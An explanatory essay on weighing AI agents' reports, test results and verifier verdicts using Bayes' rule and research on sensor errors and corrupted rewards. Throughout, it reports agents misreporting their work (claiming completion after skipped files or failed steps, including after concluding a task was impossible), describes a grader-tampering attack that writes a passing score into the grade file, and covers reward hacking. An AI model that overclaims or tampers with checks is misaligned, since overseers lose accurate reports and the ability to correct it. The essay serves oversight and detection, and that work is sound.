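# Weighing good and bad news about AI agents when sensors may be unreliable

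## The overseer's problem and the ideas needed to state it

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and then writes an account of its work. An overseer, which may be a developer, a safety team or another program, has to decide what to do with the result. The overseer rarely follows every action, so it judges the agent from indirect signs, such as test results, alerts from a monitoring program or the agent's own report. Any of these signs can be wrong, and a capable agent can sometimes affect them. The overseer therefore has to decide how much a favourable sign should count compared with an unfavourable one. Doctors, statisticians and philosophers of science worked on versions of this problem long before AI agents existed.

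### A coding agent reports that it has finished

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to an existing program. Forty-five minutes later, the tests pass and the agent reports in its final message that the feature is complete and working. The developer can accept the change and build on it, inspect it (read the code, run other checks), or stop the agent and undo its work. Inspection takes time, which the developer hoped to save by delegating.

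Developers are in this position every day. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hand off a task, then use the agent's report to decide what to review, accept or look into further. In one conversation from the paper's data, a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept starting up with tables missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this would ensure they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded any chunk of database instructions that began with a comment, and all of them began with one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) records a similar exchange. A developer asked for an item-by-item check, the agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, and the developer's next message was an error about a missing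 database column.

Passing tests does not prove that an agent's work is finished either. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Zeng, Liu and Lin gave agents long programming tasks with some public tests and a larger hidden set for grading. One agent's page-layout engine passed every public test but got the size of "floats" (elements that text flows around) wrong. The public tests had 2 cases on floats and the hidden tests had 22. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written and that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after a correction for how often they rejected human work that the projects had merged. Some rejections were about style rather than faults, so the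 gap between passing tests and being accepted is partly due to different standards for finished work.

### Sensors and their errors

Here, a *sensor* is any channel through which the overseer learns how the agent is doing, such as a test suite, a monitor, a physical instrument, a model that scores outputs, or the agent's own report. A reading is *good news* if it indicates success or safety and *bad news* if it indicates failure or danger.

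The developer in the example has good news from two sensors, but the two are not independent. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass, so an agent's report of success often repeats the test result. If the agent wrote the tests itself, they also reflect its misunderstandings of the task.

A sensor can give good news when the truth is bad, a *false pass*, or bad news when the truth is good, a *false alarm*. Much of the technical literature concerns *verifiers*, programs or models that accept or reject an AI system's output, and treats acceptance as the "positive" result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, therefore uses "false positive" for wrong work that a verifier accepts. In medicine, a false positive is a false alarm, because a positive test result means that the test found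 the disease.

| What happens | Plain term | Papers on verifiers | Medical testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good news, but the truth is bad | false pass | false positive | false negative |
| Bad news, but the truth is good | false alarm | false negative | false positive |

A sensor has *signal integrity* if its reading still depends on the facts, even if the reading contains errors. A thermometer that reads two degrees high still has signal integrity, but it loses it if it gets stuck on one reading. Gupta and Joshi list four sources of error in a verifier: wrong reference answers, faults in extracting or comparing the answer, weaknesses of the checker itself, and access that lets the AI system alter the checker or its surroundings. Such access makes *tampering* possible, which means changing what a sensor reads without changing the facts it should report. Zeng and colleagues tried tampering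 with early versions of their own graders. In one attack, a background process wrote a score of 1 into the file that held the grade, so the step passed whatever the state of the code.

An agent's report can be wrong without any such interference. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an *overclaim* as a final response that reports work the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the delivered work is correct.

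### How far a reading should move belief

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{reading})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{bad})}$$

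The vertical bar stands for "given". The term on the left is the odds that the work is good once the reading is in, and the next term is the odds before it. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the reading than its denial does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains. How much a reading should change the odds depends only on this ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives the example of two medical tests, one that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and another with 60% and 20%. Both have a ratio of 3, so a positive result from either should triple the doctor's odds that the patient is sick.

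We can do the same calculation for a coding agent's report with figures from Zeng and colleagues. Across nine models, 65% of the steps in their tasks failed the hidden checks, so the odds of success before any report were 35 to 65, or 0.54. Agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 73/52, or about 1.4, which raises the odds to 0.76, a 43% probability of success. Such a report lowers the chance of failure only modestly, from 65% to 57%.

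The other sessions ended with a list of gaps or with no final report. They make up 27% of the passed steps and 48% of the failed ones. Such an ending multiplies the odds of failure by 48/27, about 1.8, and raises its probability from 65% to 77%. Bad news therefore raises the probability of failure by twelve points here, while good news lowers it by eight, even though neither is deliberately given extra weight.

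The ratio also depends on which model is reporting. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in that study, failed 43% of all steps and 26% of the steps it reported as complete. For Grok 4.7, the weakest, the figures were 86% and 82%. These rates imply that a report of completion has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.1 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.3 from Grok 4.7.

A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. A verifier that passes 70% of bad work and raises a false alarm on 30% of good work has this ratio, since it passes 70% of everything. The same is true whenever the two error rates add up to 100%, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the training signal also vanishes at that point. A tampered sensor also ends up with a ratio of 1, and its past error rates are then no guide, because they describe the sensor when its readings still depended on the facts.

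### Why unequal treatment looks like bias

An overseer who believes failures readily and successes grudgingly looks prejudiced. Nothing in the formula above refers to whether the news is welcome. Economists even use unequal treatment as a test for irrational updating. *Belief updating*, a laboratory experiment on reactions to financial news, adds separate weights to Bayes' rule:

$$\log(\text{new odds})=\delta\,\log(\text{old odds})+\begin{cases}+\gamma_{\text{good}}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} & \text{after good news}\\[4pt]-\gamma_{\text{bad}}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} & \text{after bad news}\end{cases}$$

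Here the odds are those of the better outcome, *q* is the probability that a signal is correct, and δ is the weight on the earlier belief. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives the earlier belief, good news and bad news a weight of 1 each. A "pessimistic updater" gives bad news more weight than good news.

There is only patchy evidence that people have a general tendency toward wishful thinking, which extra suspicion of good news might correct. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their own intelligence and beauty. Their subjects responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but did not properly account for the strength of bad news. The experiment with financial news found no such asymmetry. Neither did Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, who tested more than 1,500 people on matters such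 as cancer survival rates. A developer whose reputation depends on the agent may be closer to Eil and Rao's subjects than to Thaler's, but this would have to be shown for that developer.

A better defence starts from the fact that overseers of AI agents have no guarantee that good and bad signals from their sensors are correct equally often. In the financial experiment they were, because participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns, one with five blue and three red balls, the other with five red and three blue. A single *q* therefore covers both kinds of signal there, and weighting them unequally is an error.

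Philosophers make the same point in general terms. *Bias*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviews a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, often the norm of treating like cases alike. The reviewer stresses that the cases must be relevantly alike, so an admissions policy is not biased because it treats better-qualified applicants differently from worse-qualified ones. Doctors have long treated positive and negative test results differently for the same reason. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cases and correctly clears 93% of healthy men. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by about 10, while a negative one divides them by a little over 3, so a doctor who gives the positive result more weight is reading the test correctly.

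So the overseer who discounts good news owes an account of the relevant difference. (To *discount* a reading is to let it move belief or action less than it would if taken at face value.) There are four candidates:

- The sensor may err mostly in one direction, so that its good news is less reliable than its bad news.
- The agent may be able to influence the sensor, and its training usually favours behaviour that produces good readings.
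- One kind of mistake may cost more than the other, as when a missed fault does far more damage than a needless inspection.
- The overseer may not know how reliable the sensor is, and may want a decision that holds up even if it is poor.

None of these holds automatically. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, gives some support to the one about direction: all nine reports that lacked support in the record asserted completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial work. But Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, so an overseer using such a checker should discount bad news rather than good. A false alarm can also be the more harmful error. If the agent is halfway through converting a live database, stopping it may do more harm than letting it finish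 with a small fault.

### Believing less and acting more carefully

One-directional error and influence over the sensor both change the likelihood ratio, so they affect what the overseer should believe. Unequal costs affect only the decision. A fault in a payment system is no more probable because it would be expensive, but the expense changes how sure the developer should be before accepting the work. People disagree about whether unknown reliability calls for a different belief or only for a more careful choice.

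Philosophers of science have argued over this boundary for decades. Richard Rudner argued that value judgements are part of science itself. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that a scientist's proper task is to assign probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act on them. Whether working scientists can keep to that task is still in dispute.

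Jeffrey's division of labour has a practical advantage for an overseer. A developer might accept the 57% chance of failure that remains after a report of completion if the code is for a throwaway prototype, but inspect every line if it is for a payment system. The probability is the same in both cases. If the developer instead raised it to 80% because payments matter, and then also demanded unusual certainty before accepting the work, they would count the seriousness of a mistake twice. A colleague who later used the 80% to make a decision about the prototype would be more cautious than the prototype warrants.

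This separation is hardest to maintain when no person reads the sensor. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error. Each attempt earns a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the system's current way of choosing what to do, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to different responses. In the variant that Gupta and Joshi survey, the policy writes several responses to the same problem, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training favours the responses that score above the group's average. The verifier's reading is used directly in the next adjustment, and nobody first estimates how likely it is that an accepted answer is right. A developer who trusts one false pass accepts one piece of bad work, but training on false passes can teach the policy to produce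 more of them.

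## When a sensor errs more in one direction

Some sensors make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. That alone justifies giving their good and bad news different weights, because the weights follow from the sensor's two error rates. This holds even if the overseer doesn't suspect the agent of anything and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

### A lenient test suite and a strict one

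Return to the developer whose coding agent has reported a finished feature. Suppose that the project's test suite passes 95% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. It then raises a false alarm on 5% of good work and gives a false pass to 30% of bad work. The likelihood ratios are

$$\text{after a pass: }\frac{0.95}{0.30}\approx 3.2\qquad\qquad\text{after a failure: }\frac{0.05}{0.70}=\frac{1}{14}$$

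A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by 3.2, and a failure divides them by 14. If the developer starts at even odds, a pass raises the probability of good work from 50% to 76%, while a failure lowers it to 6.7%. The failure changes the developer's belief more, even though the developer applies the same rule to both results.

To check these weights for bias, the developer can compare the average probability after a test with the probability before it. Starting from even odds, the developer should expect a pass 62.5% of the time and a failure 37.5% of the time. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.625 × 76% + 0.375 × 6.7%, or 50%, the same as at the start. Failures move belief further but occur less often, so the two balance. If the developer instead distrusted good news on principle and let a pass multiply the odds by only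 2, a pass would lead to 67% and the average would drop to 44%. This weighting would be biased, because the developer could expect to become more pessimistic just by running the tests.

Swapping the error rates reverses the weights. If a strict test suite fails 30% of good changes and passes only 5% of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a change is good by 0.70/0.05, or 14, while a failure divides them by only 3.2. A developer with this suite should readily believe a pass but look again after a failure.

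Let *p* be the rate of false passes and *a* the rate of false alarms. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by (1 − *a*)/*p*, and a failure divides them by (1 − *p*)/*a*. As long as the two rates add up to less than 100%, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass exactly when *p* is larger than *a*. Halving the lenient suite's false passes to 15% doubles the factor for a pass, from 3.2 to 6.3, but raises the factor for a failure only from 14 to 17. Halving its false alarms instead doubles the factor for a failure and barely changes the factor for a pass. So an overseer deciding how far to trust a pass mainly needs to know how often the sensor passes bad work.

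If the false-alarm rate is zero, the sensor is a *one-sided check*. Its failures are reliable, but a pass means only that it found no fault, so no number of passes can outweigh a single failure. Passes from two independent suites of the same quality as the lenient suite would multiply the odds by 10, which is not quite enough to offset one failure. Running the same suite twice would add nothing, because it would miss the same fault again. Language models that judge other models' work also share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

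### How far to believe an agent's report

Agents' reports about their own work mostly err in the same direction as the lenient suite. Smyth and colleagues measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and examine three code repositories for security, infrastructure and release problems. Each model could take in all of a job's files at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

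The researchers searched the record of each run for text from every file. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of unopened files. In the 774 incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The reports in the first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete runs, were misleading.

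These counts limit how much evidence such a report can provide. If we assume, in the agents' favour, that no agent reported a gap after opening every file, then 100% of complete runs and 80.4% of incomplete runs would produce a report without an admitted gap. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.24, which would raise the probability of a complete review from 32% to 37%. An explicit claim to have read everything could have a ratio of at most 1.9, since 52.8% of incomplete runs made one. On the same assumption, an admitted gap would be conclusive evidence that the review was incomplete.

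To test whether agents skipped only unimportant files, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. An overseer would have been right to take an admission seriously.

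These rates come from demanding work. The researchers chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and five jobs are a small sample of what agents do. The misleading share of incomplete runs also varied widely by model, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to hand parts of the job to *subagents*, helpers that the main agent starts and directs. More runs then covered every file, but the reports on reviews that stayed incomplete were no more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of them still failed to disclose the gap.

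Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real sessions of ordinary software development and compared every claim with the agent's record. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 reports (37%), and 57 had three or more such claims. The 37% is not a false-pass rate, because the errors differ greatly in importance. One agent created four files of pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when the new total was 10. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had run on the previous version.

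Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that an agent took back after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. That figure probably exaggerates how often errors run in this direction, since a developer has more reason to challenge a false "done" than an overly pessimistic report. The unsupported reports in AgentSWE, which did not depend on complaints, also mostly overstated the work, but there were only nine of them.

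In many of these cases, other good news was true. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request, the proposed change the user was waiting for, was not updated. The tests checked the code and not where it was pushed, so a developer would have been wrong to take them as confirmation of the report.

The size of the bias depends on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the company's database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Among failed conversations, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but only 3% of telecom cases. Even if agents claimed success after every real success, the claim would be only a little over twice as likely after a success as after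 a failure in the airline and retail tasks, compared with about 30 times as likely in telecom. In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can check the result independently. With only one such domain, though, something else about telecom may explain part of the gap.

Advani also studied agents that manage personal apps and write "success" or "fail" into a status field when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success". For those two, the field has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so an overseer can ignore it.

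How an overseer asks may also affect whether an agent reports a failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models reported success in 22.8% of responses after being shown a tool call that had visibly failed. In the three models tested first, the rate was near zero with neutral prompts and 85% in forced-choice scenarios. The scenarios also differed in content, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But an overseer who insists on a yes or a no could make the agent's report less informative.

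### When a claim of success says almost nothing

Even when an agent does most tasks well, its reports can be nearly useless for telling its successes from its failures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, changing settings and finding things in a browser. The stronger agent was a system built on the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. The percentages and likelihood ratios below follow from the paper's counts.

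| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 290 of 361 (80.3%) | 113 of 361 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were true | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Solved tasks that ended with a claim | 92% | 85% |
| Failed tasks that ended with a claim | 90% | 48% |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| Admitted failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent claimed success after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures. An overseer who knows the agent's record should put the probability that it solved the task at 80.3% before reading its report and 80.7% after reading a claim of success. A claim of success from the weaker agent raises the probability from 31% to 45%.

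The weaker agent's claims are more useful for separating good work from bad, even though only 45% of them are right, compared with 81% of the stronger agent's. That difference comes from how often each agent solves the task, so judging the claims only by the share that are true would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The stronger agent almost never reported bad news. It had a command for declaring failure but did not use it once in roughly 9,100 calls to the model, so an overseer had no such admissions to give extra weight to. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and an outside content filter stopped one.

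The admission counts, 142 against 0, exaggerate the contrast between the two agents. The weaker agent's 214 claims and the 147 runs in which it used up its 100 steps add up to 361, so most of its admissions probably came when it ran out of steps, which the overseer could have seen without being told. The stronger agent's instructions also reserved the failure command for unrecoverable errors. A separate component checked beforehand whether each task was possible, and the instructions told the agent not to second-guess that check. The component refused 20 tasks, all of them impossible, and let seven other impossible ones through. In four of those seven, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but claimed success anyway. The 20 refusals probably account for most of the solved tasks that ended without a claim. Excluding those refusals raises the likelihood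 ratio of a claim only to 1.1.

An overseer can judge an agent's claims better by also watching how the agent works. The stronger agent's claims were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but 41% of the time when made after more than fifty. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm from signs such as how much the agent writes, phrases like "not working", and screens that stop changing. At one setting, on runs not used to calibrate it, the alarm went off in 41% of failures and 5.6% of successes. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 7, while silence divides them by only 1.6. For the stronger agent, the probability of failure rises from 20% to 64% after an alarm and falls to 13% without one. Silence was even weaker evidence of success in the media player and the word processor, where the alarm caught none of the few failures, than in work across several applications,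 where it caught 61%.

Browser agents show much the same pattern as the desktop agent's claims. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites in ways that a competent user could notice and work around, then ran six agents on 519 tasks. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. The agents' overall failure rates on these tasks covered a similar range, from 55.5% to 84.8%, so declaring a run finished seems to have been very little evidence of either success or failure.

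Some of the agents in that experiment had themselves relied on a faulty sensor. In one group of tasks, the website returned a message that looked like success but changed nothing on the server, and 70% of the runs failed. The agents should have reloaded the page to check. An agent that skips this step believes the false message and reports success. The report errs in the same direction whether or not the agent knows it is false, so the overseer can do the calculation without determining what the agent believed.

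### Checkers that reject good work

Programs that mark answers to mathematics problems usually err the other way, by rejecting correct answers. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, tidies it up and compares it with a reference. A wrong answer seldom matches by accident, but a right one can easily be written differently from the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four collections. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on a harder collection.

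Tiny differences in how an answer is written can cause a rejection. *TinyV* (2025) lists examples from a large set of mathematics problems, including an answer that had "∞" where the reference had "+∞", and one that left out a space in "2 x". Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, so an overseer who took every rejection as proof of a mistake would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

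Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these false alarms without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewritten answer must be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were supposed to handle. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. With one of these settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the errors. Real answers do not contain such variations at the same rates, so the percentages do not carry over to everyday use, but they show how much a checker's decisions depend on a setting that reports of test results rarely mention.

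One of the four checkers also switched from rejecting wrong answers to accepting them as the numbers got larger, because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. When Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them if the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. It never rejected a harmless rewrite of a right answer, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of these rewrites because it could not process the text. If a system records "no verdict" as "wrong", each missing verdict becomes a false alarm.

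Language models used as judges mostly lean towards accepting answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares a strict rule-based script, which rejected a correct formula because of the box drawn around it, with OpenAI's model o3, which gave credit for answers that listed only some of the required solutions. Gupta and Joshi's survey has error rates for both kinds of checker on the same benchmark, MATH-500, and for a third that doesn't fit the pattern. The last two columns apply the formulas for *p* and *a*.

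| Checker | False passes | False alarms | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection divides the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | no limit in this sample | 9.6 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, altered answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 | 2.5 |

The rule-based checker's acceptances are much stronger evidence than its rejections, while the opposite is true of the language-model verifier. AceMath-7B-RM is also a language model, yet it rejects good answers far more often than it accepts bad ones, at least on a test set whose wrong answers researchers made by corrupting right ones. Someone who assumed that every model-based judge is lenient would give AceMath-7B-RM's verdicts the wrong weights.

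Another weakness of judges of whole agent runs is that they read the agent's own account. Advani gave five language models the records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on examples with known outcomes, scored 0.83. Confident closing phrases made judges more likely to call a task complete, whether or not it was. So when such a judge agrees with the agent that the task is done, the overseer has little more evidence than the agent's claim.

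Test suites for code can err in either direction. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in one programming benchmark lowered measured success rates by up to 19–29%, so the original tests had been passing faulty programs. When language models wrote new tests to close similar gaps in other benchmarks, 62% of those tests wrongly rejected the known correct solution. The survey concludes that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and can't be predicted just from whether it is "rule-based" or "model-based".

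### Finding out which way a sensor errs

The overseer therefore has to measure the direction of error separately for each sensor. This takes a sample of work known to be good, which gives the rate of false alarms, and a sample known to be bad, which gives the rate of false passes. Checking only accepted work is not enough, because the share of it that is good depends on the agent's success rate as well as the sensor's errors, as the two desktop agents show. A small sample also cannot show that an error never happens. If a checker rejects all of 100 bad items, its true rate of false passes could still be around 3%.

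Seemingly minor choices in how a model is used can change how strong its silence is as evidence. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra in two ways to find false claims in agents' reports. When it was only asked whether a report contained any, it flagged 60% of the false claims and 4% of the sound ones, so its silence multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by only 2.4. When it followed a procedure that made it compare each claim with the record and look for known types of error, it flagged 87% and 2%, and the factor rose to 7.5. An alarm is stronger evidence than silence in both versions, multiplying the odds that a claim is false by 14 in the first and 39 in the second. The people who labelled the claims also designed the procedure, so the labels and the procedure may share some mistakes.

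Everyday experience is a poor substitute for such a test because it reveals false alarms more readily than false passes. A developer who investigates a failed test soon finds out if it was a false alarm, but developers rarely investigate a pass, so a false one stays hidden until something breaks. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents let them down, and the failures they rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. An overseer who relies on remembered mistakes will tend to underestimate false passes and trust good news too much. Inspecting a random share of the accepted work corrects for this.

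The measurement also goes out of date when the agent changes. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. These checkers therefore raise more false alarms as agents improve. Gupta and Joshi cite the opposite problem in a verifier that works without a reference answer. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by about 3 for weak models and only 1.2 for strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues moved their alarm, unchanged, to a version of the desktop agent with a stronger planning model, its false alarm rate tripled.

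## When the agent can influence the sensor

Measured error rates also stop applying when the agent can change the sensor. An overseer who suspects interference usually distrusts passing results, on the assumption that interference can make work look better than it is but never worse. This assumption cannot be justified from the readings alone, and in some settings it is false.

### A reward that may be corrupt

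*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that learns from rewards that may be wrong. An overseer who learns from test results has the same problem, so the paper's main findings apply there too.

In their model, the agent moves between *states*, the situations it can be in. Each state *s* has a *true reward* between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. The agent never sees this number. It sees an *observed reward*, which a *corruption function* produces from the true one:

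$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here the dot marks the true reward, the hat marks the observed reward, and the subscript on *C* allows the corruption to differ from state to state. The function may leave the reward unchanged in many states. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward. In another example, which really happened, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high score while it lost every race.

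The agent can average out ordinary noise by repeating an observation often enough, but it can't average out this kind of corruption, because the sensor in the shower reads 1 every time.

The paper evaluates an agent by its worst-case *regret*. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew from the start which world it was in, and the worst case is the possible world where that regret is highest.

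### Every world has a mirror image

The same sensor readings can fit two worlds with opposite true rewards. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0.7. In the world we would naturally assume, the shower has broken the sensor and baking really is worth 0.7. We can build a second world by replacing each true reward with 1 minus that reward and choosing the corruption so that the readings stay the same.

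| Activity | Reading in both worlds | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the mirror world, the shower reading is correct and the baking reading is inflated. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, no matter how long it explores or how well it reasons.

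If the robot acts for ten steps, every plan earns a total of 10 across the two worlds, because the two true rewards of any activity add up to 1. Always baking earns 7 in the first world and 3 in the mirror, while always showering earns 0 and 10. A robot that knew which world it was in could earn 7 in the first and 10 in the mirror, for a total of 17. The two regrets of any plan therefore add up to 17 − 10 = 7, so at least one of them must be 3.5 or more. Dividing the time equally between baking and showering gives a regret of exactly 3.5 in each world. The worst plans have a regret of 7 in one world, so even the best plan only halves the largest regret.

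Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If the agent considers every reward function and every corruption function possible, each world it considers has a mirror that it also considers. The same addition shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that no learning method succeeds without some assumption about the world.

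The proof treats good and bad news alike. Any record of readings that fits the hypothesis "the high readings are false" fits a mirror-image hypothesis, in which they are true, equally well, so data alone never favour distrust of good news. An overseer who distrusts good news has added an assumption about the direction in which the readings err.

Suppose we add that assumption to the model, so the robot's designers can rule out any corruption that lowers a reading. Both worlds in the table remain possible, because the only corrupted reading in each is inflated, so the robot still does not know whether to shower or bake. But if it tries a third activity and reads 0.1, it can drop that activity for good, because the true reward is at most 0.1. A reading of 1 still does not narrow down the true reward.

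### Limiting how much can be corrupt

The paper's positive results rest on a different assumption, which limits the amount of corruption but not its direction. Under this assumption, the designers have made some states safe, for instance by bringing the agent back to the lab, and at most *q* of the remaining states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that readings are always close to the truth, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In those examples, a corrupt state can read 1 and be worth nothing.

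Even when corruption is limited, an agent that has only its own rewards to go on can do badly. The paper considers two such agents. One maximises observed reward and may end up in the shower. The other, a Bayesian agent, starts with a probability for each possible world, treats the rewards as evidence and maximises the expected *true* reward. In a set of worlds constructed in the paper, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that are not known to be safe. With 100 such states, they lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This happens even though at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go wherever it likes, and good states are plentiful.

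The Bayesian agent fails because, after exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its readings. In another world with the same readings, that state is nearly worthless and the state with the lowest reading is the best. One corrupt sensor gives a bad state too high a reading and the other gives a good state too low a reading, so an overseer who worried only about inflated readings would miss the second error. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a Bayesian agent can do well in the worlds it considers likely. But if its initial probabilities are wrong, no amount of experience in such a world will correct them.

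A partial remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if the state is corrupt, no other observation can contradict the reading. The paper calls the alternative *decoupled* feedback. Suppose there are two states, and from each of them the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If at most one state is corrupt, the agent can be certain of both values, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. If the agent could observe only the reward of the state it was in, three of the four combinations of 0 and 1 would remain possible.

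In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case at most *q* observations are wrong, so the majority is right. For a developer with a coding agent, a safe state corresponds to a clean machine that the agent has never been able to touch, with the original tests on it. Rerunning the tests in the agent's own workspace is not an independent check, because the agent may have altered that workspace. A clean machine corrects both false passes and false failures, so the developer doesn't need to know which way the agent would tamper. It does not help if the tests themselves miss the fault. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about human supervisors, who may make the same misjudgements wherever the agent asks.

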